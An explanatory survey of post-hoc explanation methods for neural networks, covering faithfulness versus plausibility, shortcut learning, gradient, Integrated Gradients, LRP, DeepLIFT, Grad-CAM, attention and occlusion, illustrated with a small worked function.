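# Explaining trained neural networks after the fact, and what human feedback adds

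## What it means to explain a trained network after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, computed after training without changing the model. The model is usually a neural network that sorts photographs, medical scans, texts or loan applications into classes and returns a score for each class but no reason. The explanation may be a heatmap laid over a photograph, a number beside each word of a text or each column of a table, or a much simpler model that imitates the network on inputs similar to a given case. Developers use such explanations to look for errors. Lenders in the United States also have a legal motive, because they must send the principal reasons to any applicant they refuse. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the law as requiring those reasons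 to reflect the real basis of the decision.

### A network as a function

A trained network is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features x1 to xd, and returns one score per class. The features might be the brightness values of a photograph's pixels or entries in a loan application, such as income and debt. The network computes the scores through layers of units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, for instance one that replaces every negative sum with zero. During training, a program adjusts the weights in small steps over many labelled examples until the scores fit the labels.

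If a network had only one linear layer, its weights would be enough to explain its output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from this case, where the score is w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters in every picture. This doesn't hold in a deep network, because a unit whose sum falls below zero passes nothing on, so the weights that feed it can have no effect for one picture and be decisive for another. The units in the middle layers also have no ready-made meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that single units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. The number of weights is another difficulty. The network studied in the 2013 paper is small by present standards, yet its last layer alone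 has about four million.

Some researchers have still tried to read networks directly, by breaking them down into parts that people can name. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both pursued this on a large scale and have since turned to narrower, more practical aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describe these changes.

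A gradient takes much less computation, since one backward pass through the network produces all of it. It lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes very slightly. If the entry for a pixel is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Near a given picture, the gradient therefore supplies the weights of a linear function whose scores almost match the network's. Simonyan and colleagues read those weights as they would a linear model's. They took the absolute value of each entry and arranged the results into a map in the shape of the picture.

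### Explanations computed afterwards

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two things people may mean when they ask for an interpretable model. They may want transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works, or they may be satisfied with a post-hoc explanation, which conveys something useful about the outputs but may not explain how the model produced them.

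Models that are readable by design are meant to be transparent. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes them as models whose form is restricted so that people can follow them, and she wants them to replace explained networks wherever the stakes are high. One of her examples uses three rules about age and past crimes to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. But readability is a matter of degree. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, and a decision tree with thousands of branches fails it. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) know of no established readable form for large language models, although *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is an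 attempt at one. Where no readable model exists, post-hoc methods are often the only option.

An explanation can be local, giving the reasons for one decision, or global, describing patterns that hold in general. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the examples of an applicant who wants to know why their loan was rejected and a scientist who wants to know how galaxies form. Most of the methods in the following sections are local, and their explanations can apply to a very narrow range of inputs. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

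Methods also differ in what they produce. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving each feature's contribution to one output. An attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over the pixels, is called a saliency map. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, practitioners used attributions more than any other kind of explanation. Measuring a feature's contribution means comparing the actual input with one in which the feature is missing. Since a pixel always has some value, someone has to choose what will stand for a missing one, such as black, grey, or the average over many pictures. The input or set of inputs chosen for this purpose is called the baseline.

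A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the network, either near one input (a local surrogate) or everywhere (a global one). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local method. LIME deletes words from a text or greys out patches of an image, records how the network's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are an attribution, so surrogate and attribution explanations overlap.

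A surrogate can match the network's outputs and still misdescribe how it works. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record and never receives the defendant's race. In the data she has worked with, age and record both correlate with race, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. Someone who took the surrogate as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model rates a person as high risk because he is black. Comparing the two models' outputs on people in the data would not reveal this error. It can be found by changing a person's race while holding age and record fixed, because only the surrogate's output would change.

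### Faithful, plausible, useful

Most later work relies on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness by the model's behaviour on a particular input instead of its reasoning process, because behaviour is easier to test. From here on, faithfulness means how well an explanation matches what the model does. Rudin's example shows that this must include what the model would do if the input were different. The definition doesn't settle every question, since Shanklin and colleagues proved that three published tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation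 to pass every test, because an account simpler than the model must lose something, so they proposed asking how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

Suppose a classifier gives a high score for "dog" to a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The score comes mostly from the grass, because nearly all the dogs in the training photographs stood on grass. Painting out the dog barely changes the score, but replacing the lawn with sand makes it drop sharply. Most people would find a saliency map convincing if it highlighted the dog's head and legs, but that map would be wrong about the model. An accurate map would highlight the lawn and not the dog, which would look like a malfunction.

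A shortcut is a feature, such as the grass in pictures of cows, that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects real cases. Networks that had learnt cows from pictures of pasture failed on a cow at the beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learnt to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because developers usually test on a random part of the data they collected for training, where the shortcut still works. In a toy example from the same paper, a network had to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the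 moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to guessing when the shapes changed places. Its accuracy on the first kind of picture could not have shown whether it used shape or position. A faithful explanation might show this, which is one of the main reasons for wanting one.

A map can highlight the dog in a picture even when the model relies on the lawn. One reason is that some methods mark much the same parts of a picture whatever class they are asked to explain. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially alike, and she observes that saliency maps tend to pick out edges. Training can also move a map onto the object while the model still relies on something else. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small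 pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that went with the label. They then trained networks under a penalty that pushed the attributions onto the garment. The share of the attribution that fell on the garment rose by as much as 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy on pictures with the shortcut scrambled rose by 1.6 points at most. These gains measure different quantities and aren't directly comparable, but in tests on pictures with only the garment or only the shortcut, the penalty also shifted the networks' reliance weakly and inconsistently. Conversely, some maps from networks trained without the penalty scored high on faithfulness because they marked the coloured square.

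*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports that, in one widely used set of brain images, a model can predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. A heatmap centred on the tumour is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on the tumour to make its prediction.

Usefulness is also distinct from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users who trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights will make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answers. The case is contrived, since such a system would have to detect when the model errs. But users would also benefit if better-looking explanations merely tended to accompany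 correct answers, and an experimenter who measured only users' decisions could mistake that benefit for evidence of faithfulness. Conversely, a printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a loan officer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. That seems right when nobody knows how the model works. The argument is weaker for experiments in which the researchers built in a shortcut themselves and know what the model relies on.

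### What people can do with an explanation

People can test explanations by using them. In forward simulation, one of the tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Other tests give people a practical task, such as finding a model's mistakes or reaching a diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students judged the same pictures both times, so a second look may account for part of the change. When such a test fails, the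 cause can be hard to find. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that success requires an accurate model, a faithful explainer that meets the user's needs, and a user who understands its output.

People can also correct explanations to change the model. In explanatory interactive learning, a person marks what the model wrongly relies on, and the developer retrains it accordingly. Ribeiro and colleagues tried a simple form of this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. It was right on 94% of posts held back from training but on only 57.3% of web pages about the same subjects, because it had learnt to rely on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Crowd workers with no training in machine learning read the explanations and struck out words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those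 words. After three rounds of under four minutes each, it did much better on the web pages. Deleting a word permanently removes it from the model, but a penalty on a heatmap does not guarantee that the model will stop using a feature, as Dembinsky's garments show.

Finally, people can rate explanations, typically by choosing the better of two, and a developer can train the explainer to produce the kind they prefer. This changes the explanations without changing the model. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility matters most here because the ratings measure plausibility. Lipton warned early on that an explainer optimised to satisfy subjective demands may come to produce convincing but misleading explanations, whether or not anyone intended it.

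### A function small enough to check by hand

A photograph has far too many features for anyone to verify an attribution with pencil and paper. The sections on methods therefore share a running example with three features, which one can think of as the score a small network gives to one class:

f(x1, x2, x3) = min(x1 + x2, 1) + x2·x3²

The first term adds x1 and x2 but never exceeds 1. The second multiplies x2 by the square of x3. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where f is 2, and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), where f is 0. With each feature either at its actual value or at its baseline value, there are eight cases:

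| x1 | x2 | x3 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

There are several defensible ways to divide the output of 2 among the three features. One unit comes from the capped sum, for which either x1 or x2 would have been enough. Switching x1 off changes nothing when x2 is present, but x1 alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so giving x1 all of that unit, half of it or none is defensible. The other unit comes from the product, which needs both x2 and x3. That is a reason to split the unit evenly, but x3 is squared, so near (1, 1, 1) the output responds more strongly to a small change in x3 than to the same change in x2. The formula is fully known, so the disagreement is over how to divide credit, and each method uses its own rule.

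The evidence about these methods ranges from mathematical proofs to reports from people who use explanations at work. Proofs, automated tests and experiments where researchers plant a known answer mainly show whether an explanation is faithful to the network, and experiments with readers mainly show whether it is useful. The training experiments test whether human corrections and ratings improve the model, the explanation, or only how the explanation looks.

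## Explanations computed from gradients

Most neural network software can already compute gradients, because training uses the same procedure, backpropagation. The software first runs the network forward on the input and stores the value of every unit. It then starts with the number 1 at the class score and works back towards the input, multiplying by the weight on each connection and adding the results wherever several routes meet. At a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative sum with zero, it passes the number on only if the unit's sum was positive on the forward run. The whole gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Most later methods modify this procedure, usually because the plain gradient produces noisy maps or assigns zero to features whose effect has levelled off.

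### The plain gradient

A pixel in a colour photograph has three brightness values and so three gradient entries. For their saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three in absolute value:

M(pixel) = max over the three colours of |∂S/∂x(pixel, colour)|

where S is the class score. They also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, a public competition in image recognition. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had learnt from class labels alone and never received an object's position. The maps therefore carry information about where objects are.

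The running example shows the levelling-off, known as saturation. At (1, 1, 1), x1 + x2 is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in x1 or x2 does not change the first term. The second term, x2·x3², has derivative x3² = 1 with respect to x2 and 2·x2·x3 = 2 with respect to x3. The gradient is therefore (0, 1, 2). The zero for x1 is correct for tiny changes, yet x1 alone can raise the output from 0 to 1.

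### Gradient times input

Whether that zero is a mistake depends on the question. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts the total value of two investments after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradient, (1.05, 10), which favours the second investment. If she has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and wants to know where the final $115,000 came from, she needs each gradient multiplied by the amount invested. This gives $105,000 and $10,000, which ranks the first investment higher.

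Gradient times input applies the second calculation to any network. The attribution of feature i is

xi · ∂f/∂xi

and costs no more than the gradient itself. In a linear model without a constant term the products add up to the output exactly. In the running example they are again (0, 1, 2), because every feature equals 1, and they sum to 3 although the output is 2. Two errors partly cancel here. The capped sum contributes one unit to the output but receives nothing, while the product contributes one unit and receives three, because it is steeper at (1, 1, 1) than it was on average on the way up from zero.

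The multiplication also gives any pixel with the value 0 an attribution of 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if 0 encodes black, a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. They add that the multiplied maps look sharper, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself.

### SmoothGrad

The same paper is mainly about noise. Gradient maps of photographs are typically speckled with bright pixels that seem unrelated to anything in the picture. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates at scales too small to matter. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient can jump where two pieces meet. When they altered a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, the gradient entries for a single pixel changed considerably, but the predicted class stayed the same.

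Their remedy is to add random noise to the picture, compute the map, repeat this n times and average:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. Using more than about 50 noisy copies made little noticeable difference, so a map takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. With a noise standard deviation of 0.15, its expected result in the running example is about (0, 1.02, 2). The attribution to x1 is nonzero only in copies where the noise lowers x1 + x2 from 2 to below 1, which happens in roughly one in a million.

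Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 photographs and judged their smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradient maps, which is evidence only of plausibility. They acknowledged that the speckles in the plain maps might accurately show a network relying on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing would remove part of the explanation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses SmoothGrad, with about 50 copies, and leaves that question open.

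### Integrated Gradients

To give a saturated feature its due, a method has to use gradients from the region where the feature still had an effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed collecting them along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. With a black baseline, the points on this line are darker copies of the photograph, from entirely black to full brightness. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over them and multiplies by the distance each feature travels:

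IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the running example, the line consists of the points (α, α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The first term is min(2α, 1), which rises until α reaches 1/2 and is flat afterwards. Its gradient in both x1 and x2 is therefore 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, which averages to 1/2 for each input. The second term has gradient α² in x2 and 2α² in x3, which average to 1/3 and 2/3. Adding the contributions from the two terms gives attributions of (1/2, 5/6, 2/3), which sum to 2.

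The sum comes out right for a general reason. Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. To derive it, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the IGi. The two are still equal for an ordinary ReLU network, because the function is continuous at its kinks and the line normally crosses each kink at a single point.

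A computer approximates the integral with an average over m points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral within 5% on most of their networks, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. If the attributions don't add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, m is too small.

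Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and the same derivation shows that any path from the baseline to the input gives a complete attribution. If the path in the running example raises x1 first, then x2, then x3, the attributions are (1, 0, 1), which also sum to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it treats interchangeable features alike. Others found counterexamples to their stronger claims of uniqueness, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of conditions that only the straight-line method satisfies. Other researchers have used different paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important features first, which reduced the noise outside the object in its example of a flower pot.

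### What the baseline changes

The factor xi − x′i gives zero attribution to any feature equal to its baseline value. With a black baseline, the pixels of the black ball receive none, however much the network relies on them. With a white baseline, the ball can receive attribution, but the white background can't. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, each pixel is compared with an average of its surroundings, so the difference is large at edges and in fine texture and close to zero inside an even patch. The map can then highlight the ball's rim, but the middle of a large ball receives almost no attribution.

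Changing the baseline also changes the path, which may then miss the region where a feature had its effect. If the three features of the running example are pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, the results for the input (1, 1, 1) are as follows.

| Baseline | f at the baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Mid-grey (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 9/8 | 0 | 7/24 | 7/12 | 7/8 |
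| White (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the mid-grey baseline, x1 + x2 has already reached the cap, so x1's attribution drops from 1/2 to 0. The white baseline is identical to the input, so there is no difference to explain. Blurring this evenly white picture would not change it, so a blurred baseline would also give zeros. All three rows satisfy completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, but they recognise that this isn't enough. An attacker can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", and a map computed from that baseline would contain traces of the microscope. They therefore also ask that the baseline carry no signal. They prefer black to random noise partly because the resulting maps look cleaner, which is a reason based on plausibility.

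Several alternatives avoid relying on one colour. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) describes an earlier proposal to average the attributions from a black and a white baseline. A drawback is that the averaged attributions sum to the output minus the mean of the two baseline outputs. The paper's own method needs no separate baseline. Another option is to use many training images as baselines and average the resulting attributions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that each choice makes an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

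No calculation can determine which assumption is right. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they chose the black background. For DNA, they used either the usual frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence, which keep its composition but destroy its order. Photographs have no equally obvious baseline, and a heatmap published without its baseline is hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore want researchers to report the baseline with the heatmap.

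### Passing credit back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, begins with the output itself instead of the number 1 and divides it among the units of the layer below, then among the units below those, until it reaches the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the amount at each unit its relevance and require the total to stay the same from layer to layer. Their basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input added to its sum:

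Ri = Σk (ai·wik / Σh ah·whk) · Rk

Here ai is the value of unit i, wik is the weight from i to unit k in the layer above, and the sum in the denominator runs over all inputs of k. If k has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 9 and −3, they receive relevance 9 and −3. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the inputs had added 9 and −8.9, they would have received 540 and −534. The ε-rule therefore moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε, which loses a little relevance. Users often mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the ε-rule to the last layer of a network for tissue images and a different rule to the layers below.

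Bach and colleagues cautioned that keeping the total constant doesn't make an explanation meaningful. For example, dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives the correct total, but every pixel receives the same sign as the prediction, so the map shows no evidence against the class even where there is some.

The ε-rule doesn't fix saturation in a ReLU network either. A network can compute the first term of the running example as 1 − h, where h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At the input, h is 0, so the constant 1 accounts for the whole term and gets all the relevance, leaving none for x1 or x2.

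DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, repairs this by comparing every unit with its own value at the baseline, which they call the reference. At each nonlinearity it replaces the gradient with a ratio of differences, the Rescale rule:

m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's summed input)

The backward pass then multiplies these ratios together as it would gradients, and the attribution is the final product times xi − x′i. In the example, the sum inside h falls by 2, from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, while h falls by 1, from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. The two minus signs on the way cancel, so x1 and x2 each receive 1/2, as with Integrated Gradients. Apart from one extra forward pass for the baseline, DeepLIFT takes no more computation than a gradient. It also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. If a ReLU stays at zero until x exceeds 10, its output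 just above 10 is tiny. At that point gradient times input abruptly assigns x slightly more than 10, whereas DeepLIFT assigns it the tiny output.

Multiplication can make attributions add up to the wrong total. If the backward pass uses ordinary derivatives for the product in the running example, x2 and x3 each receive one unit, although the product contributes only one unit in total. With the capped sum included, the attributions are (1/2, 3/2, 1), which sum to 3 instead of 2. Ancona and colleagues used a similar function to prove that DeepLIFT loses completeness when features are multiplied together, and they found that it gave poor results on a text network whose units multiply one another.

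A deeper disagreement concerns the minimum of two numbers. For min(x1, x2) at (3, 1) with a zero baseline, both the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients attribute the entire output to x2, the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider that misleading, because both inputs matter to a minimum, so they added a second rule, RevealCancel, which tracks positive and negative changes separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that the rule averages the effect of the positive part before and after adding the negative part. Here it gives 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss nearly the same case and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. They seem right, since raising x1 above 3 would change nothing, but lowering it to 0 would remove the output.

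"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" raises a different objection to DeepLIFT and LRP, which can give different attributions to two networks that return identical outputs for every input. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) are the same function, but at (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole. Someone interested in the network's behaviour should want equal attributions, while someone interested in its internal computation might accept the difference, though it may not reflect anything of interest.

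### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation grew out of an attempt to visualise what single units respond to. An earlier technique, the deconvolutional network, also sends a signal backwards, but at each ReLU it checks only whether the signal itself is positive and ignores the forward run. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that it produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network, which lacked the pooling layers whose stored positions the technique uses. They combined its check with that of ordinary backpropagation:

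pass the signal R through a ReLU with sum z only if z > 0 and R > 0

Guided backpropagation still takes one forward and one backward pass, and its pictures are crisp. But the result is no longer the gradient of anything, and discarding negative signals removes evidence against the class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also stress this loss of evidence in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. The map also depends very little on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtained almost the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer". Guided backpropagation also fails randomization tests, which check whether a map changes when the network's weights do.

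Grad-CAM was their answer to the lack of class-specific maps. It works on convolutional networks, in which each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learnt pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are closest to object parts but still have a position, and computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every grid. It then averages the gradient over the Z cells of grid k to obtain one weight, and adds up the weighted grids:

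wk = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Ak(cell)

map = ReLU(Σk wk·Ak)

If one grid responds to whiskers and has weight 2 for "cat", while another responds to floppy ears and has weight −1, the map is high over the whiskers, and the final ReLU sets the cells over the ears to zero. The backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM takes even less computation than a full gradient.

Grad-CAM's map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks studied, and is enlarged to cover the photograph. It can show that a cat mattered to the prediction but not whether the cat's stripes did. Multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map restores the detail but also brings back that method's defects. On the ImageNet localisation task, Grad-CAM's error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for maps from the plain gradient on the same network. This shows that Grad-CAM's maps find labelled objects better. But if a network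 relied on the lawn around an object, a faithful map should do badly on this test, because it would highlight the lawn.

### Where the methods coincide

Several of these methods differ less than their descriptions suggest. Ancona and colleagues showed that one can write the ε-rule of LRP and the Rescale rule of DeepLIFT as backpropagation with a changed factor at each nonlinearity. If a unit turns the sum z into σ(z), and its sum at the baseline is z′, the factors are:

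- σ′(z) for the gradient
- σ(z)/z for the ε-rule, when ε is negligible
- (σ(z) − σ(z′))/(z − z′) for the Rescale rule

For a ReLU, σ(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, and so is the derivative. The ε-rule is therefore the same as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Sarpong and Commey state this only for networks without biases, the constants added to each unit's sum. The two statements are compatible because Ancona and colleagues assign the biases their share of the relevance. The equality then still holds, but the features' relevances no longer add up to the output. The running example's capped sum is such a case.

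On a linear model, gradient times input, LRP's ε-rule, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all agree if the baseline is zero. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also matches the ε-rule if the network has no biases and its nonlinearity σ satisfies σ(0) = 0. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped nonlinearity for which σ(0) = 1/2, the ratio σ(z)/z can become enormous near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then failed to produce meaningful maps. DeepLIFT usually came close to Integrated Gradients with a fraction of the computation, except where features multiply. Grad-CAM reduces to an older method, CAM, on the restricted architecture for which CAM was designed. Agreement among these methods is weak corroboration, since it may follow from the algebra.

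### Text and transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient has one entry for each of these numbers. Readers can't interpret a single entry on its own, so a token's score is usually a sum over its embedding. Summing Integrated Gradients this way preserves completeness. When a model generates text, a separate set of scores is computed for each token it produces.

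Choosing a baseline is again difficult for text, because no word represents the absence of a word. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any valid text, and reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. In an older translation network, the method attributed the German output "Morgen" mostly to the input word "morning". In a question classifier, the scores revealed a shortcut in which the name "charles" counted as evidence of a yes-or-no question.

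A large attention weight in a transformer does not necessarily mean that a token is important to the output. In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, using positive weights that sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early to treating such weights as a measure of importance, because in the recurrent networks of the time a token could also influence the output by other routes. In a transformer, information also bypasses attention through direct connections between layers, and by the later layers each position already holds a mixture of many tokens. Even within one layer, a position's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight, so a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 adds less than a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5.

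The dispute became prominent in 2019, when Jain and Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights in recurrent text classifiers often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the network learns its attention together with its other weights, so replacing the attention weights for one text at a time doesn't yield a model that training would have produced. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't refute the first. Their reply weakens the substitution experiment, but it doesn't show that an attention weight measures a token's contribution to the output. The weights correctly describe one step of the computation, and a user who needs token scores has to account for the remaining steps.

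LRP is one way to do so, if it has rules for those steps. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to rate attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, but did not rate the tokens. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions had rules for the attention blocks but none for the nonlinearities in the blocks between them. Attention itself is difficult because it multiplies the weights by the values, both of which depend on the input, and DeepLIFT lost completeness when handling products.

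AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors and has further rules for the other operations in a transformer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient, so one backward pass scores every token. The paper applies the method to forecasting and averages the absolute scores over many cases to estimate each variable's overall importance.

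Halving restores the correct total, but it makes the result depend on how the network groups its multiplications. If a network computes the second term of the running example as x2·(x3·x3), halving at each product gives x2 and x3 half a unit each. If it computes the same term as (x2·x3)·x3, x2 receives a quarter of a unit and x3 three quarters. The objection about identical networks therefore applies again, here to the operation that transformers use most.

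Later work has extended the method. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for a token's position in the text. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that the software keeps for computing gradients. Its program follows this record backwards and normally handles an operation once relevance has arrived from everything that used its result, so a new architecture doesn't need a hand-written procedure. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes the output to components inside the network instead of to tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with deleting one token at a time, a more direct method that needs no propagation rules but requires a separate forward pass for each token.

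## Explanations computed by removing features or fitting a simpler model

A gradient describes how a model's output responds to tiny changes in its input. Other methods remove features, run the model again and compare the outputs. They don't need access to the weights, so they also work on a decision tree or on a commercial model that outsiders can only query. But they need many runs, and someone has to choose what replaces a missing feature.

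### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. It sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records the drop in the output:

φi = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

For photographs, the feature is usually a square patch, because removing a single pixel rarely changes the output. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Covering each in grey, one at a time, takes 196 runs, and the original picture takes one more, so a map takes 197 runs. For text, researchers delete one word or sentence at a time and usually call the procedure leave-one-out.

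In the running example, the output at (1, 1, 1) is 2. Removing x1 leaves it at 2, and removing either x2 or x3 lowers it to 1, so the attributions are (0, 1, 1). Neither x1 nor x2 gets credit for the capped sum, because the sum stays at its cap when either one is removed, while x2 and x3 each get full credit for the product. The attributions add up to the output only because the missing credit for the sum happens to equal the extra credit for the product.

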